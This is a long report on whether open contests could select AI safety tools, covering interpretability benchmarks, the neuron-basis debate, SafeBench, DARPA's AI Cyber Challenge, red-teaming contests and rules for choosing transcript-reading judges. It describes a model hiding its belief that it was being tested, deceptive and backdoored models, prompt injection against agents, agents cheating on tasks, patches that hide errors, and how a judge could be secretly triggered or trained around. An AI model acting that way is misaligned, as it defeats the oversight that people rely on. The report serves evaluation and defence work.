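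Real investigations provide some evidence about natural behaviour, but they have no complete answer key. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their text-producing tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found signs that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. They supported the finding with other methods. Such agreement is reassuring if the methods work differently, but methods that read the same activations could all be wrong in the same way. Agreement also does not show how many problems all the methods missed.

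AuditBench partly addresses this problem by planting flaws in several ways. A tool that works across these methods is more likely to work on an unfamiliar flaw, though Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which method best imitates future models.

### The dispute over single neurons

An organiser would also have to decide whether entries must explain a model in terms of a particular kind of unit. Researchers developed SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In one image model, a neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones.

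In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. He counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, and estimated that about 90% of these sides in the language model Qwen3-32B had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. A neuron's jobs can look unrelated when one developed from another. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

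Cammarata called this a working hypothesis and warned that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. The following month, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) reported more exact tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the relevant parts of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have unrelated jobs.

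Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme largely supported them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output, as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to two unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, but adds "John" for both. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

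In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) objected that Goodfire's figures on weak activations all came from one model. Inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons at each word and the largest 21.5%, compared with 7.8% in Goodfire's test. The share fell with size, but the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest.

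These findings can all be true. Each neuron might have a clear function, even if a large model uses too many of them at once for anyone to follow the whole calculation. The researchers are also partly measuring different things under the name "clean", and they define "neuron" differently. Mueller and colleagues use it for any single number in an activation, while Goodfire uses it only for units in certain layers.

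Practical tests may be a better guide than the argument over definitions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already traced circuits using neurons instead of SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models.

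### Would a contest help or come too early?

People who favour a contest can point to what shared tests have already achieved. Mueller and colleagues write that before their benchmark, researchers often compared new methods using their own one-off tests. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports techniques that improved results in both tracks of a later competition on the same benchmark. Chanin could expose the faults in SAEBench because it was public and widely used.

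Comparing interpretability tools is also somewhat urgent. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If people can learn less from what models write, they will depend more on tools that examine the models' internals, and will need to know which of those tools work.

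The case against a contest is that it rewards whatever its organiser can measure. Chanin warns that unreliable measures lead researchers to pursue changes that only look like improvements and to miss real ones. A contest held in 2024 might well have been for the best SAE, and researchers would then have spent years refining a type of tool whose value was in doubt by 2025. Mueller and colleagues called the right unit of analysis "hotly debated", and researchers were still arguing about it in late 2026.

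The leading teams have also changed their aims. Google DeepMind's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven colleagues, December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from breaking models down completely to monitoring them and finding the causes of bad behaviour.

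A contest would risk freezing the field mainly if it fixed the kind of tool or made a winner permanent. A contest that scored tools only on whether they helped an auditor find planted behaviours would let SAEs, neurons and plain chat compete on equal terms. It would also need sound models, several planting methods and enough repeated runs to tell a real lead from luck. The evidence is already good enough for such a contest, with results that expire as models and auditors improve, but too weak for a standard like SHA-3, which NIST meant to last at least 20 years.

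## What have open contests for AI safety tools produced so far?

Open contests in AI safety, run by several organisations, have produced new tests, working software and large collections of attacks, but no winning entry from those described here became a shared standard. In most of these contests, the task was to break particular AI models rather than to build tools for testing models in general.

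### SafeBench

SafeBench came closest to a contest for evaluation tools. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran it from March 2024 to April 2025 with money from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Entrants submitted benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with the software to run and score them. According to the center's *$250K in Prizes*, a benchmark had to measure safety separately from general ability, and entrants normally had to publish their code and data.

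The contest received nearly 100 entries. The judges considered how clearly each one measured safety, how much good it would do if models improved on it, and how easily people could evaluate the results. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* lists eight winners.

| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Whether a model can solve 40 professional-level hacking exercises |
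| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions in material it reads |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How vulnerable models are to backdoors, secret triggers that switch on bad behaviour |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether an agent can exploit 40 critical flaws in web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether jailbreaks for text models also work on models that accept images |
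| Poser | $20,000 | Whether a method can detect a deceptive model from its internals alone |
| SAD | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its situation |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether a model can correct errors in biology lab instructions |

Poser is the most relevant to interpretability tools. It contains 324 pairs of models. In each pair, one model is consistently well behaved and the other only appears to be. An organiser could use the well-behaved models to measure false alarms, which isn't possible with AuditBench.

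The four judges had two months to choose. If two judges read each entry, each had about 50 to read. The timetable also set aside no time for outsiders to attack the entries, whereas cryptanalysts had nearly four years to attack the SHA-3 candidates.

The Center for AI Safety gave only a sentence or two of explanation for its choices, which is too little for outsiders to check them. It said that the three top winners applied to leading models, addressed current safety problems and used large datasets, although one of them, Cybench, has just 40 tasks. One judge, Dan Hendrycks, worked at the Center. Another, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board during the contest. These connections don't show that the judges were biased.

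### How long the winning benchmarks lasted

Researchers at Stanford built Cybench, as Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* describes. The British and American AI safety institutes and Anthropic had all already used it by the time it won the prize.

A year later, Cybench was too easy for the best models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it tried, succeeding on all ten attempts at each. The company concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about leading models. Anthropic had also found grading errors that marked some correct solutions as wrong.

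Other evaluators have noticed the same problem. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that models may soon exhaust this type of hacking exercise. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company had found public cybersecurity benchmarks "totally saturated" by late 2025 (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). Armadin sells its own security testing, so it benefits if people believe this, but Anthropic's result supports the claim.

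A perfect score still shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but it doesn't show how much more the model can do or which of two perfect scorers is more dangerous. Cybench was useful for about two years, but a benchmark that lasts only that long would make a poor permanent standard.

The winning benchmarks have been maintained unevenly. BackdoorLLM began as a benchmark of attacks, and its builders later added defences, as the title of their conference paper shows (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *BackdoorLLM*). AgentDojo, which Invariant Labs built with the university ETH Zurich, was designed to let people add new tasks and attacks. But Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, list it among security benchmarks that do not get regular updates. They were presenting a rival benchmark that they hope to update every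 quarter. SafeBench's announcement offered prizes for finished work and did not mention money for maintaining it.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with the health research agency ARPA-H. Teams built working systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help, and DARPA judged them. These systems don't evaluate AI models, but the contest shows how hard it is to compare complicated AI tools fairly.

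Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*, for which they examined the finalists' code and the organisers' records. Some of these researchers belonged to finalist teams or worked for the company that organised the contest, and the winning team helped fund the study.

By their count, a semifinal reduced 42 teams to seven, though CyberScoop puts the original number at 90. In the final, the seven systems ran unaided for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models. The systems searched versions of real open-source programs that contained 63 known flaws. The organisers wrote most of these flaws for the contest, so that the AI models could not have seen them in training.

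A team earned one or two points for an input that triggered a flaw in a program and three to six for a repair, and faster submissions earned more. Wrong submissions reduced the team's total for that program, but the penalty was mild. The examples in the study fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of submissions that were correct. A team with half its submissions correct kept about 94% of its points, and a team with 40% correct kept about 87%.

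Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize with 392.8 points, far ahead of Trail of Bits, which scored 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to how reliably the systems ran. The second- and third-placed systems stopped making progress partway through, probably because one very large program filled their disks. Another team lost most of its repair points because of a bug in its submission code.

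The researchers also tried ordinary techniques on the same 63 flaws under laboratory conditions, and standard flaw-finding software triggered 34 of them. They concluded that a system applying such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Reliability is valuable in a tool that other people have to run, but because the scores depended on it, they are a poor guide to which team had the best methods.

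Automatic checks missed many bad repairs too. Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to a minimal AI repair program and to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and had experts read every repair that passed all the automatic tests. The experts rejected 46% of the minimal program's repairs and 38% of Claude Code's. Some of the rejected repairs stopped a program from crashing without fixing the underlying error. The two leading teams did better, with about 16% and 21% of their repairs wrong.

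The organisers improved one rule after the semifinal, where a team had to trigger a flaw itself before it could earn points for repairing it. In the final, they tested each repair against the inputs that all seven teams had found, so a weak repair could fail on an input found by a rival. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests could let systems attack one another's repairs.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. The organisers initially counted 18, while Zhang and colleagues count 25. Four of the systems were already open source when DARPA announced the winners, according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025), and the others became open source later. The systems were built for large cloud clusters, but many open-source developers need something that runs cheaply on one machine. A follow-up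 project, OSS-CRS, has begun making the systems easier to use.

### Contests to break AI models

In a red-teaming contest, participants attack AI models to find their weaknesses. The organisers judge the models and the attackers, but they can also turn the successful attacks into a test for later models.

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to trick 13 models into harmful actions that the user would not notice. Software checked whether the model had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios an AI judge also assessed the model's final message. Attackers succeeded at least once against every model. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

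These rates depend partly on who attacked which model. Suppose experts succeed in 10% of their attempts on either of two models, and beginners in 1%. If experts make half the attempts on the first model but a tenth of those on the second, the success rates will be 5.5% and 1.9%, even though the models are equally secure. Gray Swan made such an imbalance less likely by hiding the models' names and shuffling their order for each participant. Most models also faced a similar number of attackers, so a seventeenfold difference is probably not due to luck alone.

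The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the contest and helped design it, and the developers' models were among those tested. Automatic scoring made favouritism harder, but the sponsors still influenced which situations the contest covered. Gray Swan published the test software but withheld most of the attacks. It gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's models and gave the full set to the British and American institutes.

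According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the agency helped with the analysis because real attackers adapt to each defence, so a model can do well on a fixed list of old attacks and still be easy to fool. In the competition, attacks that worked on the sturdier models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was less common.

An earlier contest by the UK institute and Gray Swan had a prize pool of $171,800, with contributions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It produced 1.8 million attempts, which researchers filtered into a benchmark of 4,700 attacks, according to the Center for AI Safety.

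OpenAI organised and funded a larger contest in August 2025, offering $500,000 for new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model it had just released for anyone to download. Entrants could report up to five problems, with enough detail for others to reproduce them (Infosecurity Magazine). More than 5,900 people took part and submitted over 600 entries, according to MCML, a German research centre whose team finished in the top 20. The judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, among others.

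In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders but noted that it had not made clear which flaws it already knew about, how it would choose which ones to fix, or whether the outsiders' findings would change anything. Holistic AI, which finished in the top ten, gained publicity regardless, using its award to promote its AI governance product.

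NIST ran the pilot of its Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, and any adult living in the United States could take part. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the autumn of 2024. They tried to make three models give harmful meal advice, plan nonsensical trips or reveal the endings of films.

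Humane Intelligence then invited some of the 30 highest scorers to a security conference that October, where they attacked office software from four model owners. They also tested one of NIST's own tools, its published list of AI risks, by assessing whether it was a useful guide for this work. A third exercise, with Singapore's media regulator, looked for bias in nine countries and languages and produced data for new benchmarks.

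Kennedy and colleagues, who include people from Humane Intelligence and the Singapore regulator, argue that such events let the public help decide what counts as harm. Their short paper explains how the exercises worked but reports few results, so it doesn't show whether large groups of volunteers find problems that a developer's own staff would miss.

### Contests with answers to check

Two other contests scored safety methods objectively. In one, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, organisers planted secret triggers in language models, and teams competed to recover them. Because the organisers knew the triggers, they could compare methods without relying on a judge's opinion. VIPL, a Chinese research group whose team won one track, reports that it beat the runner-up by 12.1% on the main measure. The contest's sponsors included Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

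Stanford's AIMS laboratory opened a different kind of contest in April 2026, described in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026). Entrants submit software that predicts how AI models will respond to test questions they haven't yet answered. Testing 100 models on 1,000 questions, for example, takes 100,000 trials. If an evaluator runs only 5,000 and the software accurately predicts the other 95,000, the evaluator spends much less money on testing. Entries were due in August, and AIMS planned to announce the winners in September.

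AIMS can check the predictions against models' real responses, so this is a rare contest that directly measures how good an evaluation method is. But accurate predictions would not show that the questions were worth asking, because software could perfectly predict a model's score on a safety test too flawed to show whether the model is safe.

### How the contests compare with SHA-3

| Contest | What the organiser judged | Could rivals attack entries? | Public reasons | Judge's stake |
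|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 | Tools | Yes, for nearly four years | Long reports on each round | NIST had no entry |
| SafeBench | Benchmarks | No period set aside | A few words per winner | One judge was on OpenAI's board |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Tools | Indirectly, through shared test inputs | Scoring rules and a later study | Organisers had no team |
| ARIA pilot | Models | Does not apply | Design, but few findings | Organisers did not make the models |
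| Gray Swan | Models | Does not apply | Method and results, but few attacks | Sponsors' models took part |
| OpenAI | Reports of flaws in its model | No period set aside | Unclear at launch | OpenAI staff helped judge |
| Stanford | Prediction software | No period set aside | Score on hidden questions | University laboratory |

In the SHA-3 contest, people who designed entries often attacked their rivals' entries too. The nearest equivalent in AI is a tournament that Amazon ran for university teams. Some teams started with a coding model that Amazon had built for the contest and tried to make it safe, while others built automatic attackers to defeat the resulting models (*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025)). Amazon selected and funded the ten teams, so the tournament was less open than SHA-3.

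NIST also began its competition intending to make the winner a federal standard, though users could keep SHA-2. The organisers of the AI contests in the table announced no similar plan. Singapore's government went a little further in a 2024 contest on attacking and defending language models, which drew over 100 teams. It promised to "incubate" the winning solutions, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure Large Language Models (LLMs) Track 1* (2024). This promise offered support for further development but did not commit the government to using the solutions.

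### Are contests the most rigorous way to evaluate AI?

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue that competitions are the most rigorous way to evaluate generative AI. They would treat a test as leaked as soon as someone posts it online or sends it to a model over the internet, because models may then be trained on it. In a contest, all entrants face a new task at the same time, before it can leak. The organiser can also run their entries on computers with no network connection.

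Contestants are also good at finding organisers' mistakes, because they look for any advantage. In one contest to detect signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct answers. Contestants noticed that the files' timestamps revealed the answers.

Some organisers avoid leaks by using answers that don't exist yet. In a 2023 contest, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins that laboratories had not yet worked out, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against new discoveries. Another contest froze each AI model for three months and then tested it on software bugs reported in the meantime. Nobody can repeat such a test under the same conditions once the answers are public. Sculley and colleagues accept this because they consider preventing cheating more important than making results easy to reproduce.

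The paper draws on its writers' experience at Kaggle, a contest platform that Google owns, so they had an interest in its conclusion. Still, Cybench's history supports their criticism of fixed public tests, and the AI Cyber Challenge benefited from using new flaws and running all the systems at once.

Contests have a weaker record as a way of choosing safety tools. Sculley and colleagues define a contest as having an objective scoring rule, which excludes SafeBench and OpenAI's challenge because their judges had to decide which entries were best. An objective score can also measure the wrong quality, as when DARPA's finalists lost points because their disks filled up. A contest's result is trustworthy because its questions are fresh, but they are no longer fresh when it ends, and a shared evaluation tool has to keep working on models that don't exist yet.

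Sculley and colleagues also answer the objection that a deadline shuts out good ideas. When they combined the best entries in past contests, the result was hardly better than the winner, so they infer that the entrants had found nearly everything there was to find. That inference is reasonable for prediction problems but not for security. Combining every attack on SIKE published by early July 2022 would not have revealed the one that broke it a few weeks later.

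### How shared tools have spread without contests

Some AI safety tools have become widely used without winning a contest. Inspect spread because the UK AI Security Institute released it for free and other evaluators found it useful. Organisers of a 2024 red-teaming contest let entrants submit reports through it, and a participant writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its automatic testing a huge help.

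Developers and governments are also creating common tests without holding contests. Axios reported in July 2026 that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard way to measure how much harm a jailbreak could do. US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing the abilities of leading models. Agreeing on a test this way can be faster than running a contest for several years, but outsiders have little chance to propose an alternative, and they can't attack a classified test.

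## What rules would an open selection of AI safety tools need?

An open selection works best for a tool that builders can publish in full, that outsiders can prove wrong, and that will still be useful when the selection ends. AI safety tools differ greatly on these points, so an organiser would have to pick the kind of tool before writing rules.

### Which tools suit a competition

| Fit | Kind of tool | What an attacker could show | Main obstacle |
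|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Log formats and test-running software | Two different test runs that leave identical logs | Little need for a contest |
| Good | Statistical routines | Data for which the stated margin of error is wrong | The right routine depends on the test |
| Fair | Transcript-reading judges | A disguise that gets misconduct past the judge | The underlying AI model soon goes out of date |
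| Poor | Interpretability methods | A planted flaw that the method misses | Researchers disagree about what to look for |
| Worst | Dangerous-capability questions | A wrong answer in the key | Publication helps attackers and spoils the test |

Builders can publish all the software that runs a test while the test's questions stay secret, and a log format doesn't go out of date when a better model appears.

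Statistical routines also have a good claim to first place, because anyone can check them on simulated data. Suppose a model passes all 20 of its tasks. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 20), or zero, which implies that the model never fails. But a model that passes only 86% of such tasks would get a perfect score about one time in 20. Publishing that example would be enough to show that the routine fails. The right routine depends on how the evaluator chose the tasks, though, so no single winner would suit every test.

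Organisers can test a transcript-reading judge, such as Petri's, on transcripts with planted misconduct, so they know the correct answers. They can also test interpretability methods on models with planted flaws, but those flaws may not resemble natural ones, and researchers still disagree about which parts of a model to examine.

Questions about dangerous capabilities need a closed panel instead. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose panels of five to seven people who would examine the evidence in a secure setting and publish 200 to 500 words on whether it supports the developer's claim. They estimate that each case would take 40 to 60 hours of panel time.

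The tools best suited to an open contest are also the ones that least need one. No company gains much from a biased log format, and Inspect spread without winning a contest. A contest would probably help most with choosing judges, even though they are less suited to one, because a judge's verdicts determine how safe a model looks and whoever built the judge may be selling that model.

### CAESAR

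The fullest set of rules to borrow comes from CAESAR, the competition for ciphers that also detect tampering. Bernstein announced it in January 2013 and served as its non-voting secretary. According to the timeline of CAESAR (2019), entries were due in March 2014 and the committee announced its final choices in February 2019. The committee cut the 56 entries to 29, then 15, then seven, then six.

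The committee promised to base its decisions on published analyses. Entrants who disagreed with an analysis had to answer it promptly and in public, and anyone who lobbied committee members privately could expect to be disqualified. Both rules would be easy to apply to AI safety tools. For example, a developer that thought a judge was treating its models unfairly would have to publish transcripts that showed it.

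### Who may submit

The simplest rule would bar companies that train AI models, but the contest would then lose builders such as those who created Petri.

The rule would also be easy to evade. Bernstein points out that the NSA could respond to a ban by secretly paying consultants to enter. A developer wouldn't need secrecy, since it could invest in a start-up or fund a university group that then entered.

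Letting developers enter if they fully disclose their interests is more practical. They should disclose funding, shares and free access to models as well as employment. Even then, the disclosure would show only that a builder had a reason to bias the tool.

The call for submissions to CAESAR (2014) went further by requiring designers to analyse how someone could hide a weakness in their cipher, and to include the sentence "The designer/designers have not hidden any weaknesses in this cipher." Bernstein accepts that an attacker can easily lie. But an attacker also has to explain every design choice, which gives experts a chance to notice an explanation that doesn't hold up.

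### Could the builder tune the tool unnoticed?

Felten judged Dual_EC_DRBG by whether it could contain a trapdoor, regardless of what its designer intended. The equivalent test for an AI safety tool is whether its builder could tune it to the builder's own advantage without anyone noticing.

Suppose a developer enters a judge that uses the developer's own model and runs on the developer's computers. Outsiders can read the judge's instructions and send it transcripts, but they can't see whether its training made it lenient towards the developer's other models. The developer could also alter the model after the contest without changing its name.

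Outsiders can detect a consistent bias with enough transcripts. Suppose the judge misses 10% of the misconduct in rivals' transcripts and 15% in its own maker's. With 100 transcripts of misconduct from each group, the standard error of the gap is about 4.7 percentage points, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. With 700 from each, the standard error falls to 1.8 points, and testers would see a gap of at least two standard errors about four times in five.

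Smaller biases take far more cases to find, but they do less harm. If every developer's model misbehaves in 10% of situations, even the estimates from the judge in this example would be 8.5% for its maker's model and 9% for a rival's.

A secret trigger is more dangerous. The developer could train the judge to be fair except when a transcript contains some rare phrase, and then train its own models to use that phrase. Random test cases would almost never include the phrase, so the judge would look fair however many cases the organiser tried. Publishing the judge's parameters would let researchers keep a fixed copy and search for triggers, but finding none wouldn't prove that none existed.

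A judge built on its entrant's closed model therefore fails the test, even if the entrant is honest. An organiser could adapt Felten's remedy, a random choice made in public, by having entrants submit only the judge's instructions and code. After the deadline, the organiser would draw the underlying models at random from an approved list, excluding the entrant's own. Some entries would become less accurate, because builders often adjust their instructions to suit one model.

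The organiser could also run each judge on three models and take the majority verdict. If each model independently catches 90% of misconduct, the majority catches about 97%. But if one of them always fails to flag misconduct by its maker's models, the majority catches only 81% of that misconduct. The organiser could prevent this by never letting a model assess transcripts from its maker's models. Developers would then face different sets of judging models, and the organiser would have to check that all the sets were equally strict.

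### Who may judge, and must they explain?

CAESAR (2015) lists 17 voting committee members. Eleven worked at universities, four at companies, one at a French research institute, and one at France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. The committee included Joan Daemen, one of Keccak's designers, and Hongjun Wu, who designed JH.

Eight of the 17 CAESAR committee members had helped to design at least one entry, according to the list of entries. Every entry from a committee member reached the second round, compared with about half of all entries. Members had helped to design three of the six final choices: ACORN, AEGIS-128 and OCB.

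These people were leading designers, so their entries may simply have been better. Neither the call for submissions nor the committee's page mentions a rule requiring members to stay out of discussions of their own work, though members may have done so anyway.

The CAESAR committee's published reasons don't help outsiders judge its choices. Entrants had to agree in advance that they could not appeal and that the committee would not comment on the algorithms, except to cite the published analyses behind each selection. *end of CAESAR round 2* (Bernstein, 2016) announced the 15 designs that had reached the third round, and cited only a list of links for each. OCB's seven links were its designers' own submission and six general pages that also appeared under every other design. The announcement gave no reasons for dropping the rest of the entries.

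Bernstein defends the committee's silence about its reasons as necessary to recruit top experts, nearly all of whom accepted his invitation. An expert might privately give one unbroken cipher a 90% chance of being secure and another 60%. Those estimates are useful to a committee, but few experts want to hear years later that they called a broken cipher "probably secure". Bernstein (2021) predicted that experts who had to explain their choices would offer only safe, objective praise, and that if they had to disclose their percentages, only non-experts would be left on the committee.

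Bernstein was replying to a critic, posting as azet, who remembered teams becoming desperate because they didn't know the timetable or the criteria for promotion. The critic added that the NSA had told NIST that it knew best. Bernstein answered that he had posted a tentative five-year timeline at the start and that entrants had discussed the procedures in hundreds of public messages.

People have since asked for more explanation. When NIST was near the end of its competition to choose cryptography for small devices, Padmos (2023), in *NIST Lightweight Cryptography*, asked NIST to publish a detailed discussion of its key decisions, including its staff's different views.

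The organiser should publish its reasons for choosing the winner, as NIST did for SHA-3. Secrecy would be harder to defend for AI tools than for a hash standard, because the builder of a winning judge could gain whenever the judge scored leniently.

To protect individual experts, Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that panels issue a joint statement, which members would sign by role rather than by name. The statement would list anyone who stood aside. Members would have to stand aside if they had written a paper with a submitter in the past five years or had a funding relationship with the submitting organisation in the past two. Company researchers could advise on the record but not vote. These limits would shrink an already small pool of experts, many of whom have worked with the leading developers.

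### What to publish, and how long to allow for attacks

CAESAR's entrants had to define their ciphers completely and include a table of how many bits of security they claimed against each kind of attack. A judge's builder could provide a similar table, showing what share of each kind of misconduct the judge catches and what share of honest transcripts it wrongly flags. The builder should also publish the code, the instructions and the cases used in development. SHA-3's requirement of a free licence would suit AI tools better than CAESAR's policy of allowing patented ciphers with a warning that patents would probably reduce interest.

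If the judge is published, developers could train their models to get past it. They might do this by accident, if they use the judge during training and keep whatever it approves. A secret judge would avoid this for a while, but outsiders couldn't check it for bias. The organiser could publish the judge, keep the test transcripts sealed until each round ends, and replace the underlying models regularly.

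Attackers also need time. CAESAR's first round lasted 16 months, and the competition finished a year late because entrants and cryptanalysts kept asking for more time. In January 2018 an observer complained that it had "frustrated quite a few people". Bernstein (2018) replied that the teams had received nearly 20,000 words of comments and that the committee was waiting for their responses.

Bernstein suggests extending a competition until understanding of the attacks has stabilised. A fixed deadline would be more predictable, but it could force a decision just after someone had found a new kind of attack. An organiser could combine the two by setting a date and allowing one limited extension if someone finds a serious attack shortly before it.

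An open selection would also need a rule about weak accusations. Bernstein warns that if organisers downgraded every entry that somebody called dangerous, rivals would make superficial claims of danger. The rule could be that organisers reject an entry only for an attack that others can reproduce, and require public answers to other concerns.

### Changes after selection

During CAESAR, designers could change their ciphers only in fixed periods, which lasted about seven weeks before the second round and a month before the third. Each cipher's name included a version number, so people knew which version an analysis covered.

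The 2013 dispute over SHA-3 is a good argument for banning changes after the contest ends. A late change can invalidate the attackers' test results, and it looks suspicious even when it is sound. But an AI judge that never changes will keep its known bugs, and will stop working if a company withdraws the model it runs on.

A workable rule would distinguish repairs from redesigns by how much they change a tool's verdicts. The builder would publish a proposed change, and the organiser would run the old and new versions on a reserved set of transcripts. The change would count as a repair if the two versions disagreed no more often than two runs of the old version. A new underlying model would always count as a new entry. The organiser should also be able to withdraw a broken tool immediately, as eSTREAM's organisers did with F-FCSR.

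An open selection of AI safety tools needs software that can repeat the whole test with little effort. During the AES competition, NIST complained that changing the number of rounds in a cipher would mean estimating or repeating a large amount of speed testing. Bernstein points out that a public benchmarking toolkit solves this, because anybody can change the cipher and run the tests again.

### One winner or a portfolio

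NIST chose one design for SHA-3, while CAESAR's committee chose six for three different uses. The committee ranked Ascon ahead of ACORN for small devices, and Deoxys-II ahead of COLM for extra protection when users make mistakes. For high speed, it chose AEGIS-128 and OCB without ranking them.

A single judge would make scores easier to compare and give attackers one target to concentrate on, but a developer that wanted to get misconduct past the judge would also have only one target. The NSA reasoned similarly about DES. According to its internal history, which Bernstein quotes, a single influential algorithm "might drive out competitors" and reduce the field the agency had to worry about.

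With a portfolio of two or three judges, developers could report only the most flattering score. Suppose three equally good judges each estimate a model's rate of misconduct with a typical random error of one percentage point. The lowest estimate will average about 0.85 points below the truth. A portfolio therefore needs a rule that anyone who publishes one judge's score must publish all the scores. With that rule, a small portfolio seems better than a single winner, because users would still have a working judge if one failed.

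### An illustrative contest

AI models change within months, so a judge chosen over almost five years, as SHA-3 was, would probably depend on models that nobody still used. A faster contest would have to cover a narrower task and offer weaker assurance about the winner, because serious flaws can take years to find. Researchers took 11 years to find the fatal flaw in the scheme behind SIKE.

The following plan is an illustration with invented numbers. It would select judges to read a transcript and decide only whether the AI agent cheated on its task.

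| Months | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The organiser publishes draft rules for comment and runs an unscored rehearsal |
| 3 | Entries close, and the organiser draws the underlying models at random |
| 4–6 | Anyone may attack the entries; the organiser scores them on sealed transcripts, keeps about five and publishes its reasons |
| 7 | Builders repair their entries, and the organiser then freezes them |
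| 8–12 | Rivals and outsiders attack the finalists |
| 13–14 | The organiser scores the finalists on new sealed transcripts, some from models released since month 3 |
| 15 | The organiser announces up to three judges and publishes a full report |

With only a few entries, the organiser could skip the first elimination round and finish in about 12 months. A serious attack in the last six weeks could extend the contest to 18 months.

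A rehearsal before the scored round is worth the time. Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge held three unscored rounds before the final, using separate test material, so that both they and the teams could fix problems. Several systems still failed in the final, and more might have failed without the practice.

**Sealed cases.** The final set could contain 4,000 transcripts from five developers' models, with 500 cases of cheating and 300 honest runs from each developer. The organiser would publish a cryptographic hash of the set before scoring. It would produce most of the cheating by telling models to cheat in particular ways, and add confirmed cases of unprompted cheating, since planted cases may be easier to spot. Checking all 1,500 honest transcripts would take 1,000 hours if two people each spent 20 minutes on every one.

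The honest runs are essential. In DARPA's final, five of the 13 security alerts the organisers sent the teams were false. Systems that could only confirm an alert, by triggering the flaw it described, could not reject the false ones.

**Thresholds.** Bernstein complains that competitions have eliminated good designs because their creators chose slightly weak settings. To avoid this, each judge would give every transcript a suspicion score. The organiser would then set each judge's alarm threshold so that the judge wrongly flagged about 1% of honest practice transcripts.

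A judge would then have to catch at least 80% of the cheating by each developer's models and raise no more than 20 false alarms on the 1,500 honest transcripts. Meeting the false-alarm limit would give 95% confidence that the judge's true false-alarm rate was below 2%. A judge with a true rate of 1% would meet that limit about nine times in ten.

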